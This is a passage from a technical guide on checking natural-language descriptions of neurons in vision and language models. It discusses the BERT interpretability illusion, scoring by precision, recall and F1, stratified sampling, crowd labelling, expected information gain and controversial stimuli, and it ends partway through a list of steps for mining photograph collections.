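Kopf and colleagues checked their generated images against real photographs of the same class, but a tester has no labelled photographs of "Curly Dense Coat" to compare with. A more general check is to have someone else look at the images:

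1. Before measuring any activations, give the images to a person, or to a model that neither wrote the description nor drew the images. Don't reveal the prompt.
2. Ask what each image shows, including the background, the lighting and the main colours. The background needs its own question, because someone describing a picture of a zebra may not think to mention the grass.
3. Remove the images that don't fit the description, and record how many there were.
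4. Count the things that appear in most of the images although the description doesn't mention them.
5. Generate more images with those things changed, such as zebras in a stable or on snow, and measure the unit on them as well.

Any images to be removed should be chosen before anyone sees the activations, because knowing the activations can bias the choice. If 46 of the 50 images show dry grass, "dry grass" is a rival description, and an image of empty savanna will help to test it. A model used to check the images may have been trained on much the same photographs as the generator, so a person should check some of the images too.

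The generator can also cause the opposite mistake, where a correct description fails because the generator can't draw it. MILAN, an earlier method that writes free-form descriptions, often produces phrases such as "white areas" or even "nothing". Its average AUC in CoSy was often close to chance, and Kopf and colleagues think this is partly because such phrases are hard to draw.

Ji and colleagues met a similar problem with a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images. SIEVE's mean activation rate was 75.45% for this network and 84.40% for a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, while CLIP-Dissect's rates were 43.16% and 56.90%. The generated images differed from the aerial ones in viewpoint and texture. If a unit responds to rivers seen from above and the generated images show them from the bank, the unit may not activate, and the test will then reject a correct description. The images were probably not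 the only cause, since SIEVE's similarity to the class names was also lower for the satellite network, at 0.7393 compared with 0.7833.

The researchers conclude that verification still brings gains when the images are unfamiliar. SIEVE stayed ahead, but discarding everything below the mean raises the mean in any domain, so the activation rate is weak evidence for their conclusion. A tester can find out beforehand whether a generator suits a network by repeating the CoSy check on output units. If the output unit for "river" doesn't respond to generated rivers, the generator isn't suitable for testing descriptions of the network's other units, at least without a prompt that asks for a view from above.

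### Generated images and monkey neurons

In May 2026, Lad and colleagues applied this kind of test to their digital twins of neurons in V4 and in V1, the first stage of the visual cortex. They made two changes that someone testing artificial units could copy. First, they asked for descriptions in concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form" rather than "an eye". Second, they had Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model from Google, turn each description into fifteen prompts that kept the essential feature and varied the details listed as irrelevant, such as the object or its material. For the stripe unit, a description like "alternating dark and light bands", unlike "zebras", could lead to prompts for shirts and deckchairs.

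The scoring counts only the best image, so it discards most of what the varied prompts could reveal. Suppose a neuron is said to respond to stripes on any material. It would still pass if it fired on the zebra and on none of the other fourteen images, even though the claim about material would be wrong. Reporting the share of the fifteen images that activated the neuron would test that claim.

The control also matters because the test takes the best of several images. With fifteen random photographs, there is a 54% chance that at least one drives a neuron's response above the 95th percentile, even without rotations. The researchers report 8.8% for random photographs in V4, so their control probably had fewer tries than the descriptions. The descriptions would still have scored well above a control with equal tries, with 96.1% against roughly 54% at the 95th percentile, and 84.4% against roughly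 14% at the 99th.

The 95th percentile is also a lenient threshold because 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above it, while each description comes from the top fifteen. A generated image can pass while activating the neuron much less than any of those fifteen. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this and say that comparing the two sets of responses directly would be a stronger test.

Equal pass rates can also hide differences in how well the descriptions work. In both V1 and V4, 96.1% of neurons passed the test for activating images. But the researchers also measured which neurons responded similarly, first with the original top images and then with the generated ones. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 and only 0.25 in V1, so the V1 images had lost more of what distinguishes one neuron from another. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron also did worse in V1, where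 56.6% passed, compared with 23.5% for random photographs. The researchers suggest that language, or the models that use it, may not specify features such as orientation precisely enough.

No monkey saw any of the generated images, so the responses are the digital twins' predictions. The study includes only neurons that the twins predict well, which are 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4. The 96.1% for V4 therefore leaves out nearly half of the neurons recorded there.

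The models in the procedure also have a lot in common. The photographs come from ImageNet, the V4 twin is built on a network already trained on images, and the training data of the captioning model and the generator overlap heavily with ImageNet. All of these models may easily handle features that are common in ImageNet, and Lad and colleagues accept that this could inflate the results. Random photographs went through the same twin and did much worse, which is evidence that shared biases aren't the whole explanation. That comparison can't show whether the descriptions would hold for drawings or scientific images, which the researchers suggest trying next.

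Showing the generated images to a monkey would test whether the twins correctly predicted its neurons' responses, but it would not show what else makes those neurons fire.

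## Testing on images the description did not select

To find out what else makes a unit fire, a tester can use ordinary photographs instead of images made from the description. But photographs can also mislead, because what a unit seems to respond to depends on the collection they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed a similar problem in a language model, whose neurons seemed to represent different things in different collections of sentences.

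### The BERT illusion

BERT, a language model from Google, represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages prepared for a question-answering task, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences that activated it most in a collection.

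Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to ones about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date, and in the novels, to sentences about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only the Quora questions would have called it a song neuron, and the evidence would have seemed good. The researchers call this an "interpretability illusion", in which a unit seems to encode one simple concept because of the inputs chosen for study.

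To see how common the illusion was, two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were a neuron's top sentences or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns weren't just imagined. But they also found one in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers. A clear pattern among a neuron's top inputs therefore doesn't show that the neuron has a special meaning. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The study tested only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and some annotators found patterns far more readily than others.

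Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the space of 768 numbers, and sentences close together tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest along any direction in one collection are often neighbours, so they share a theme even if the direction itself has nothing to do with it. The researchers distinguish three ways in which the model can represent a concept:

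- A global concept has a direction along which sentences about it become more common, wherever in the space one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction too, but only within the region that one collection occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which they become more common.

The top ten sentences look much the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the researchers counted how often each of 915 common words and word fragments appeared at five levels of a neuron's activation. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It did so in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. So some of BERT's directions have a meaning that holds across all four, but most of the trends in any one collection didn't carry over to the other three.

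These percentages don't apply to vision models, which arrange their inputs differently, but the procedure that produced the illusion is the same, and its results also depend on the collection of images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested Network Dissection, a method that labels a vision neuron with the concept whose labelled regions best overlap its activations. Of 123 neurons, 69 got very different labels depending on whether the method used labelled photographs from ADE20k or Pascal. Only 7 of those 69 responded strongly to both concepts, so responding to both doesn't explain most of the differences.

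### Two explanations for the illusion

Oikarinen and colleagues agree that the choice of dataset matters, but they think the BERT illusion also arose because the researchers looked only at the inputs that activated each neuron most. Checking whether those inputs fit a description measures only recall, so a description that is too broad can score perfectly. For example, "animals" fits every zebra in the stripe unit's top images, but this check does not reveal that the unit does not respond to brown horses.

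One detail of the BERT study supports them. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. So in most comparisons, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any from the other. If the researchers had pooled the two collections, the weaker sentences would have ranked lower, where a test of the whole activation range could have found them.

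However, testing the whole activation range doesn't help if the relevant inputs are missing. If zebras were the only striped things in the stripe unit's probe set, the description "zebras" would have perfect recall and near-perfect precision even after someone had labelled every photograph. Network Dissection's labels also changed with the dataset, even though its overlap score penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. A tester therefore needs both a sample from the whole activation range and a second dataset.

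### Scores that detect both kinds of error

Tests on generated images measure precision but not recall, which is the opposite gap from tests on top images. Oikarinen and colleagues looked for scores with neither gap by running two sanity checks on 18 scores. The Missing Labels Test, described in Section 2, makes a correct description too narrow. The Extra Labels Test makes it too broad by adding labels to random inputs until the description fits twice as many inputs as it should. A reliable score should drop in both tests. The table gives the share of real units for which the score dropped, averaged over vision and language models.

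| Score | Dropped with labels missing | Dropped with extra labels | Passed both checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| AUC, as used in CoSy | 52.8% | 99.99% | no |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
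| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

To pass, a score had to exceed 90% in both columns, and to do the same for idealised units. AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against recall. F1 combines the two in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the invented pool of 10,000 images from Section 2, the description "zebras" has an F1 of 0.18 and "stripes" has an F1 of 0.96. F1 alone doesn't show whether a poor description is too narrow or too broad, so testers should also report precision and recall.

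Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Accuracy is the share of images on which the description correctly predicts whether the unit fires. The stripe unit does not fire on 9,070 of the 10,000 images, so a description that fits no image would be 90.7% accurate.

Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as a minimum, so passing them doesn't make a score good. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but it changes if someone adds a constant to all of a unit's activations. The researchers also compared scores on units, mostly in final layers, whose correct descriptions they knew. Correlation on all inputs was best at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones, though units in earlier layers may behave differently.

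### Descriptions written by GPT-4

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a weak scoring method can miss. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the real activations. The 2023 study examined 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%.

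The researchers tested each description for precision and recall. To measure precision, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether these fitted the description. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

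These error rates depend on the threshold for firing, which was any activation above zero. A higher threshold might have removed some of the responses to words that didn't fit the description, but it would also have made the neurons miss more of the words that did. The descriptions still did much better than randomly paired ones, which had an F1 of zero. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way their descriptions implied. On most tasks, changing the neurons that GPT-4 scored highest had about as much effect as changing random ones.

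The high scores are compatible with the high error rates because the original score used ten text excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but the score can detect this only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of detecting the error is about 0.5%. This score is the "top and random" correlation in the table above, which often failed to drop when descriptions became too broad.

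Researchers still use this kind of sampling. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the score to sparse autoencoders for vision models. A language model describes a feature from captions of five top images, then predicts its activations on five other top images and five random ones. Testing on new top images is better than reusing the ones that produced the description, but five random images will rarely include one that shows the description is too broad. The score had a correlation of 0.62 with people's performance on the same task across 14 images. With so few images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Agreement with people also can't reveal errors on kinds of image that neither they nor the model saw.

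### Sampling across the activation range

A fairer test on ordinary photographs could go like this:

1. Write down the description, what counts as fitting it, and the threshold for firing. Decide on borderline cases, such as a toy zebra, before looking at any images.
2. Choose a large pool of photographs that nobody used to write the description, and record the unit's activation on each.
3. Divide the pool into bands by activation, for example the very top, the rest of the firing images, those just below the threshold, and everything else.
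4. Draw images at random from every band and shuffle them together.
5. Ask people whether each image fits the description, without showing them the activations or the bands.
6. Weight each answer by the number of images it stands for, then calculate precision and recall.
7. Repeat the test on a second dataset with the same threshold, and report the two sets of results separately.

The bands are needed because a simple random sample contains too few useful images. Suppose the stripe unit fires on 500 of 50,000 photographs, and those 500 include all 100 photographs of zebras in the pool. A random sample of 100 photographs will contain, on average, one that makes the unit fire, and there is an 82% chance that it contains no zebras. If the tester instead draws 50 photographs from the 500 that make the unit fire, about ten will show zebras, so the tester can estimate the recall of "zebras" at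 about 20%.

The sample has to be drawn from all the images that make the unit fire, not just those that make it fire most strongly. If 19 of the top 20 images show zebras but only 81 of the other 480 do, a tester who looks only at the top 20 will estimate recall at 95%, when it is actually 20%.

Precision also needs images on which the unit is silent. Suppose the description is "patterned surfaces", and 2,000 of the silent photographs show polka dots or checks. With 50 labels from each group, a typical result would be:

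| Group | Images in pool | Images labelled | Labelled images that fit | Images each label stands for | Estimated images that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 500 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Unit silent | 49,500 | 50 | 2 | 990 | 1,980 |

Of the 52 labelled images that fit the description, 50 make the unit fire, for an apparent precision of 96%. Applying the sampling weights lowers the estimate to 500 out of 2,480, or 20%. Top-and-random sampling also overstates precision when the estimate isn't corrected for the large share of strongly activating inputs in the sample.

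The corrected estimate is still rough because it depends on two images. Allowing for chance, the true precision could be from about 7% to 67%, so most extra labels should go to the silent group. For a rare concept such as zebras, even several hundred labels might not be enough. A lightweight model that matches images with text can pick out silent photographs that probably fit the description, and the tester can treat these as a separate group with its own weight. The tester should still sample the remaining photographs, since the model will miss some that fit.

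Oikarinen and colleagues suggest another way to save labels: measuring precision on generated images and recall on ordinary ones. Someone who has already tested a unit on generated images then needs only a random sample of the photographs that make it fire to estimate recall. The two numbers describe different populations of images, so an F1 score that combines them needs a note on where each came from.

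### Labels from people

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that testing one description by having three people label every image in a dataset would cost about $600. They cut this to $0.72 by having two people label 90 images, chosen for how much they would affect the correlation between activations and labels. These were mainly images with unusual activations that SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, rated as likely to show the concept. They then corrected for the uneven sampling. For the same accuracy, the method needed about a thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling.

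The workers hired online gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. This is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 500 of 50,000 photographs show zebras, a person with that error rate would mark 435 of them, but would also mark 6,435 photographs without zebras. Only about 6% of the marked photographs would show zebras. If two people independently say an image shows a zebra, the probability that it does is still only about 31%. With three people, it is 75%.

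In the example with 50 silent images, each false "yes" would add 990 imaginary images to the estimate. A tester can guard against this by having someone recheck every "yes", including those for the firing images, without knowing which group each image came from. Otherwise the tester removes only the answers that count against the description.

The researchers used their method to test descriptions from five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The average correlation between labels and activations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, depending on the description method, the classifier and how the researchers combined the answers. Labelling errors lower these figures, but the descriptions probably also leave out much of what the neurons do. The best description method, Linear Explanations, was the only one designed to fit the whole activation range. Methods that used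 large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers suspect that the language-model methods produce descriptions that are too specific because they focus on the images that activate a neuron most.

This comparison is also partly circular. Linear Explanations, the winning method, used SigLIP to write its descriptions, and the evaluation used SigLIP to choose images and, in one version, to help decide which labels to trust. When the labels came only from people's answers, Linear Explanations still came first on both classifiers, but by less. On the second classifier, its lead over the next-best method fell from 0.052 to 0.028. The shared use of SigLIP may therefore account for some of the lead.

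### A second dataset and its limits

A description that is stable within one dataset still needs to be tested on another. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring stability with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the probe set, allowing repeats, and runs the description method on each. If the method returns "zebras" for 90 of 100 samples, that description gets a probability of 90%. This is a good way to find descriptions that depend on a handful of images. But every sample comes from the same probe set, so if that set contains no striped deckchairs, the samples won't either, and a unit that responds to stripes could get the description "zebras" every time.

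The second dataset should come from a different source, such as street scenes or product photographs if the first was mostly wildlife. The threshold has to stay fixed, since a new top-1% threshold would count the unit as firing even in a collection with no stripes. Averaging the results would also hide the difference between them, which is the most useful information. If "zebras" has a recall of 90% on wildlife photographs and 0% on photographs of clothes, the average depends more on how many photographs came from each source than on the unit.

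Two datasets can still have the same gaps. If neither contains a striped deckchair, testing on both won't reveal that striped deckchairs make the unit fire. When all 50 firing images in a random sample fit a description, its recall is probably above 94% in the pool the sample came from, but it may be lower in other pools.

Features that always appear together are harder to tell apart. Suppose 450 of the 500 images that make Section 3's dry-grass unit fire also show zebras, and no other images in the pool do. The description "zebras" then has a precision of 100% and a recall of 90%. Only the 50 photographs of grass without zebras lower its score. Without those photographs, "zebras" and "dry grass" would fit exactly the same images and get identical scores, however many people labelled them.

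## Comparing rival descriptions on images where they disagree

When two descriptions, such as "zebras" and "dry grass", fit every photograph so far equally well, a tester can separate them with an image on which they disagree, such as one of empty savanna. To find such images, the tester needs a list of rival descriptions and a way to work out which images will narrow it down most.

### Finding real rivals

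Two descriptions are rivals if they make different predictions about at least one image. "Striped African horses" and "zebras" are not rivals, because the same images fit both. Jhaveri and colleagues built rivals into the number puzzles they gave to language models. One puzzle starts with −9, 55 and −71. All three numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, some are positive and some negative, and at least one is a multiple of 3. Any of these four rules could be the hidden one. Trying −8, 54 and −70 would test the first rule against the other three, because these numbers break only that rule.

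There are several ways to turn a description into a rival:

| How to get a rival | Rival to "zebras" | Image that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Make it broader | "striped animals" | tiger |
| Make it narrower | "zebra heads" | zebra seen from behind |
| Name something that appears alongside | "dry grass" | empty savanna |
| Add a condition | "zebras on dry grass" | zebra in a stable |
| Add an alternative | "zebras or bicycle wheels" | bicycle wheel |
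| Add top images from a second dataset | "stripes" | striped shirt |

The last row requires a different collection of photographs. In a collection of clothing photographs, the stripe unit's top images would be striped shirts. "Striped fabric" doesn't explain the zebras, but the two sets of images together suggest "stripes". A single dataset can also supply rival descriptions if the unit's top images fall into groups. Ji and colleagues treat each cluster's description as a different function of the same neuron, but a tester can also treat each one as a rival description of the whole neuron.

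A second model can also write rival descriptions, preferably from the images alone, because a model that has been shown the description "zebras" may only reword it. The model can be prompted for varied descriptions, as in *SAGE* (2025), an agent that describes features of language models.

Before using the list, the tester should check each rival against the images already recorded, drop any that clearly fail, and merge paraphrases. If three of four entries mean "zebras" and the tester gives all four the same starting probability, "zebras" begins at 75%.

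### Expected information gain

Some images separate the rivals much better than others. Expected information gain measures how much a tester can expect to learn from an image before measuring the unit on it:

EIG(x) = H(m) − Σ P(d) × H(p_d)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here P(d) is the current probability that description d is right, and p_d is the probability that the unit fires on image x if d is right. m is the average of the p_d values, weighted by P(d). H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. H(m) is how unsure the tester is about whether the unit will fire, and the sum is how unsure they would be if they knew the right description. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which description is right.

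Suppose "zebras", "stripes" and "black-and-white animals" are equally likely descriptions of the unit. On a zebra image, the unit fires with probability 0.95, 0.93 and 0.95 under the three descriptions, so the mean m is 0.943 and its entropy H(m) is 0.3141 bits. The three separate entropies average 0.3129 bits, which leaves a gain of about 0.001 bits. On a striped shirt, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.93 and 0.05, so m is 0.343, H(m) is 0.928 bits, and the gain is about 0.62 bits, more than 500 times as much.

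| Image | "zebras" | "stripes" | "black-and-white animals" | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Striped shirt | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Panda | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Blurred striped shirt | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Brown horse | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The blurred shirt scores lower because the description "stripes" doesn't firmly predict how the unit will respond to it. An image on which descriptions disagree is useful only if at least one of them would make some result surprising.

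The best second image depends on the first result. If the unit doesn't respond to the shirt, the probability of "stripes" drops to 4%, and a panda would give 0.71 bits because it separates the two remaining descriptions. If the unit responds, the probability of "stripes" rises to 90%. A panda would then give only 0.16 bits, while another striped object would give 0.27 bits if it differs enough from the shirt to count as a separate test.

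The firing probabilities should come from measurements where possible. For images that fit a description, the precision found in earlier tests is a reasonable starting point. None of the probabilities should be 0 or 1, because one mislabelled image could then permanently rule out the right description. Asking a language model for the probabilities is risky. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave biological evidence to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked how likely various hypotheses were. Both models ranked the hypotheses better than chance, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

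The same study tested whether the formula helps to choose experiments. Each hypothesis had sixteen possible experiments. When language models picked one without the formula, the first experiment yielded at most 0.062 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for a random pick. Choosing by expected information gain, with a model trained to give accurate probabilities, yielded 0.155 bits. The trained model did no better than the others when it picked without the formula, so training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

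The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a model from the same trained family also measured the information. The formula did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5 choosing for itself when they were compared by how much probability ended up on the right answer. No one has shown that the result carries over from biology to vision units, where the tester would also have to think of the candidate images.

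### Crossing two properties

A zebra is both striped and an animal, so zebra images can't show which property matters or whether the unit needs both. A two-by-two design tests every combination: striped animals, striped objects, plain animals and plain objects. The table gives the percentage of images that would make the unit fire if each of four descriptions were correct, allowing for some misses and stray firings.

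| Description | Striped animal | Striped object | Plain animal | Plain object | Effect of stripes on animals | Effect of stripes on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stripes" | 93 | 93 | 5 | 5 | 88 | 88 |
| "animals" | 93 | 5 | 93 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "striped animals" | 93 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 88 | 0 |
| "stripes or animals" | 93 | 93 | 93 | 5 | 0 | 88 |

The main effect of stripes is the average of the last two columns. For the stripe unit it is 88 points, and stripes matter equally on animals and objects. For "striped animals", stripes make a difference only on an animal, and the main effect is 44 points. It is also 44 for "stripes or animals", where stripes make a difference only when there is no animal. To distinguish these two, the tester needs the difference between the two columns, which statisticians call the interaction.

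Testing only zebras with and without stripes gives a difference of 88 points whether the unit responds to "stripes" or to "striped animals". Only the images of objects distinguish the two descriptions. With twenty images in each group, the interaction for the stripe unit would have a margin of error of about 21 points, which is small enough to tell 0 from 88 but too large to detect a mild preference for animals.

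Colour can still confound the comparison. If all the striped animals are zebras and all the plain ones are brown horses, "black-and-white animals" predicts the same four numbers as "striped animals". The tester can add tigers and pandas, or make colour a third property and use eight groups.

The threshold can also create an interaction that isn't in the activations. Suppose stripes add 3 to a unit's activation, an animal adds 2, and the unit fires above 4. The unit fires for a striped animal, which gives 5, but not for a striped object, which gives 3, or a plain animal, which gives 2. If the tester looks only at firing, the unit seems to need both properties, even though each adds its own amount independently. With a threshold of 2.5, "stripes" would be the right description. The tester should report the mean activation for each group as well as the percentage that fired.

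### Edited pairs

Separate photographs of a striped sofa and a plain one will also differ in room, lighting and camera angle. If the tester instead edits the stripes out of one photograph, most of these stay the same, so a change in activation is more likely to come from the stripes. Testing with such pairs also takes fewer images, because each original serves as the control for its edited version. Neuroscientists use the same approach. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review of retina research, discusses controlled changes to natural images as a way to constrain models.

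An edit can easily change more than the tester wanted. Painting over a zebra's stripes also changes its average brightness, its contrast and the number of edges in the picture. An image editor asked for "a zebra without stripes" may draw a horse, with a different mane and head, redraw the grass, or slightly smooth the whole picture. The unit might respond to any of these changes.

Control edits help show whether removing the stripes caused the drop in activation. The tester can have the same editor change the grass and leave the stripes alone. If the activation falls as much as it did when the stripes were removed, the stripes are probably not the reason. The tester can also add stripes to a brown horse, which should make the unit fire if it responds to stripes. Someone who doesn't know the editing instruction should then compare the two pictures in each pair and list every difference. The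 tester can discard pairs with unwanted changes before looking at the activations.

### Maximum differentiation and controversial stimuli

Researchers have already used images on which theories disagree to study human vision. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compared two formulas that predict how good a damaged photograph will look to people. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the damaged pixels and the originals. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches.

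The researchers started with a noisy copy of a photograph and adjusted its pixels to make two pictures, one with the highest possible structural similarity and one with the lowest, while keeping mean squared error fixed. The two pictures therefore had equal scores on mean squared error but very different scores on structural similarity. If people could easily see which picture was better, the equal scores were wrong. The researchers made a second pair by keeping structural similarity fixed and varying mean squared error.

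With ten photographs and ten levels of noise, this made 200 pairs. Five people, including one author, saw each pair twice. At middle and high levels of noise, they found it much easier to pick the better picture when mean squared error had rated the two equally than when structural similarity had. Structural similarity was therefore the better formula, although the pictures revealed faults in both. Wang and Simoncelli stress that the method can refute a model but can't prove one correct. A pair that people can't tell apart is also only weak evidence for a model, because the computer may have missed a more extreme pair.

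The same logic works for descriptions. "Zebras" predicts that the unit will not fire on a striped shirt or a plain shirt, so it is wrong if the unit fires on either. "Stripes" predicts that the unit will fire on both a zebra and a tiger.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, extended the approach to models that recognise objects. They took nine models of handwritten digits and, for each pair of models, generated images that one model saw as a 7 and not a 3, for example, while the other saw a 3 and not a 7. An image's score was the lowest of four probabilities:

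score = min{A sees a 7, A sees no 3, B sees a 3, B sees no 7}

Taking the lowest means an image scores well only if both models are confident and contradict each other. The researchers aimed for a score of at least 0.75. They acknowledged that expected information gain would be better in principle, but found it hard to apply to such complex models without strong assumptions.

Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. The model that best matched their ratings learns what images of each digit look like, instead of learning only to tell the digits apart. On the ordinary digits alone, several other models matched people better. A second experiment used seven models of small photographs, 60 people and two new batches of images. The result was similar, as a partly generative model matched people best overall but not on ordinary photographs. A description that beats its rivals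 on images chosen for disagreement may likewise do worse than some of them on ordinary images, so the tester should report both results.

Images built from noise don't work well for comparing descriptions, because nobody can say whether a patch of coloured static fits "zebras". *I Am Going MAD* (2020) instead compares image classifiers by searching a large unlabelled collection for the images on which they disagree most. A model that matches images with text could do a first search for images on which descriptions disagree, and people could check the results.

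Testing descriptions of a vision unit also differs from Golan and colleagues' experiments in which step takes the most work. In those experiments, the models' predictions were easy to compute, and the human responses took much more effort to collect. With a vision unit, measuring the response takes a fraction of a second, and most of the work is deciding what each description predicts.

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have used this method to choose between rival verbal descriptions of a single vision unit. Lad and colleagues used random photographs as a control for their descriptions of monkey neurons, but did not test close rival descriptions. Recent work with the method compares whole networks as models of the brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) found that tiny, targeted changes to images distinguished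 such networks better than their prediction accuracy did. A notice from the Kriegeskorte Lab, *New Publication* (2026), announces a review of controversial stimuli in neuroscience that connects them with the theory of choosing experiments by how much information they are expected to provide. The case for using the method on vision units therefore rests on its logic and on results from these neighbouring fields.

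### When every rival is wrong

The calculation can only rank the descriptions on the list. Suppose a model wrote "zebras", "black-and-white animals" and "savanna" for the stripe unit, and nobody thought of "stripes". The tester chooses three images that separate these descriptions: a zebra in a stable, a panda and an empty savanna. The unit fires only on the zebra. If the tester starts with equal probabilities and assumes that the unit fires with probability 0.95 on images that fit the correct description and 0.05 on the rest, the tester is now 95% sure of "zebras". All three results match "zebras", so they don't show the tester that "stripes" is missing from the list.

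A striped shirt would have exposed the mistake, but all three descriptions predict that the unit will not respond to it, so its expected information gain is zero and the method will never choose it. Some of the circularity therefore remains, because the list of descriptions now determines the test images, as a single description did before.

Rival descriptions written by one model are likely to share such gaps. Lad and colleagues note that vision-language models tend to focus on objects and types of scene instead of the geometric properties that often drive units in the earlier stages of vision. Such a model could list a dozen animals and never mention stripes. Using several models may not solve the problem. Igoe and colleagues compared how much weight different language models gave to each piece of evidence and found that the models tended to depart from the experts' judgement in the same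 direction. In one of the three areas of biology, every model gave too much weight to the same kind of indirect evidence.

The list may not include the right description, so the tester has to check how well the best one predicts, as well as whether it beats the others. To do this, Golan and colleagues measured how closely each person's ratings matched the average of everyone else's. No model matched people's ratings as well as people matched one another's, so even the best models were incomplete. For many pairs of models, people saw no digit in the images, which was evidence against both models.

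A network unit normally gives the same activation to the same image, so the comparison doesn't have to allow for disagreement between people. The 0.93 for "stripes" reflects things the description leaves out, such as how bold the stripes are. Every wrong prediction is therefore due to either a labelling mistake or a fault in the description.

The check needs images that weren't chosen using the rival descriptions, such as a random sample of those that make the unit fire. In a sample of 50 such images from the invented pool, about five would show zebras. If "black-and-white animals" and "savanna" cover few of the others, the unit will have fired for about 40 or more images when every description on the list predicted that it wouldn't. Most of these would show striped shirts, deckchairs and similar items, which also suggests a description to add to the list.

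Counting errors across the whole pool would make the problem less obvious. The unit fires on 8.5% of the images without zebras, which is more than the 5% allowed for stray firings but could be mistaken for noise. All of the zebra-free images it fires on have stripes, which is a sign that the description is missing something.

The tester can also add "something else" to the list, with a firing probability of 0.5 for every image. If the four entries start out equally likely and the unit fires on a striped shirt, "something else" rises from 25% to 77%. After a second striped object it reaches 97%. Adding it also raises the shirt's expected information gain from zero to 0.18 bits, but a brick wall gets the same 0.18 bits because "something else" doesn't specify what the unit responds to. The tester can now use the formula to see that images outside the list are worth trying, but not to choose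 among them.

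## Searching for images that break a description

If the list of rival descriptions doesn't help a tester choose which images to try, the tester can search for counterexamples instead. These are images that fit the description but don't activate the unit, and images that activate the unit but don't fit the description.

A tester can use the description itself to search for images that fit it but don't activate the unit. If the stripe unit has been described as responding to "patterned surfaces", the tester asks a generator for tartan, polka dots, checks and leopard skin, and keeps the images the unit doesn't respond to. This is the usual test on generated images, except that the tester is looking for cases where the description fails.

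The search for images that make the unit fire has to start from the unit, because no prompt written from the word "zebras" leads to a deckchair. Asking a language model for "things that aren't zebras" doesn't help much either, because it could suggest almost anything, and a unit with a top-1% threshold fires on very little of it.

### Mining a photograph collection

The simplest way to look for firing images is to go through photographs that already exist:

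1. Measure the unit on a large collection that nobody used to write the description, and keep every image on which it fires.
2. Have a model that matches images with text score how well each of these images fits the description.
3. Sort them with the worst match first.
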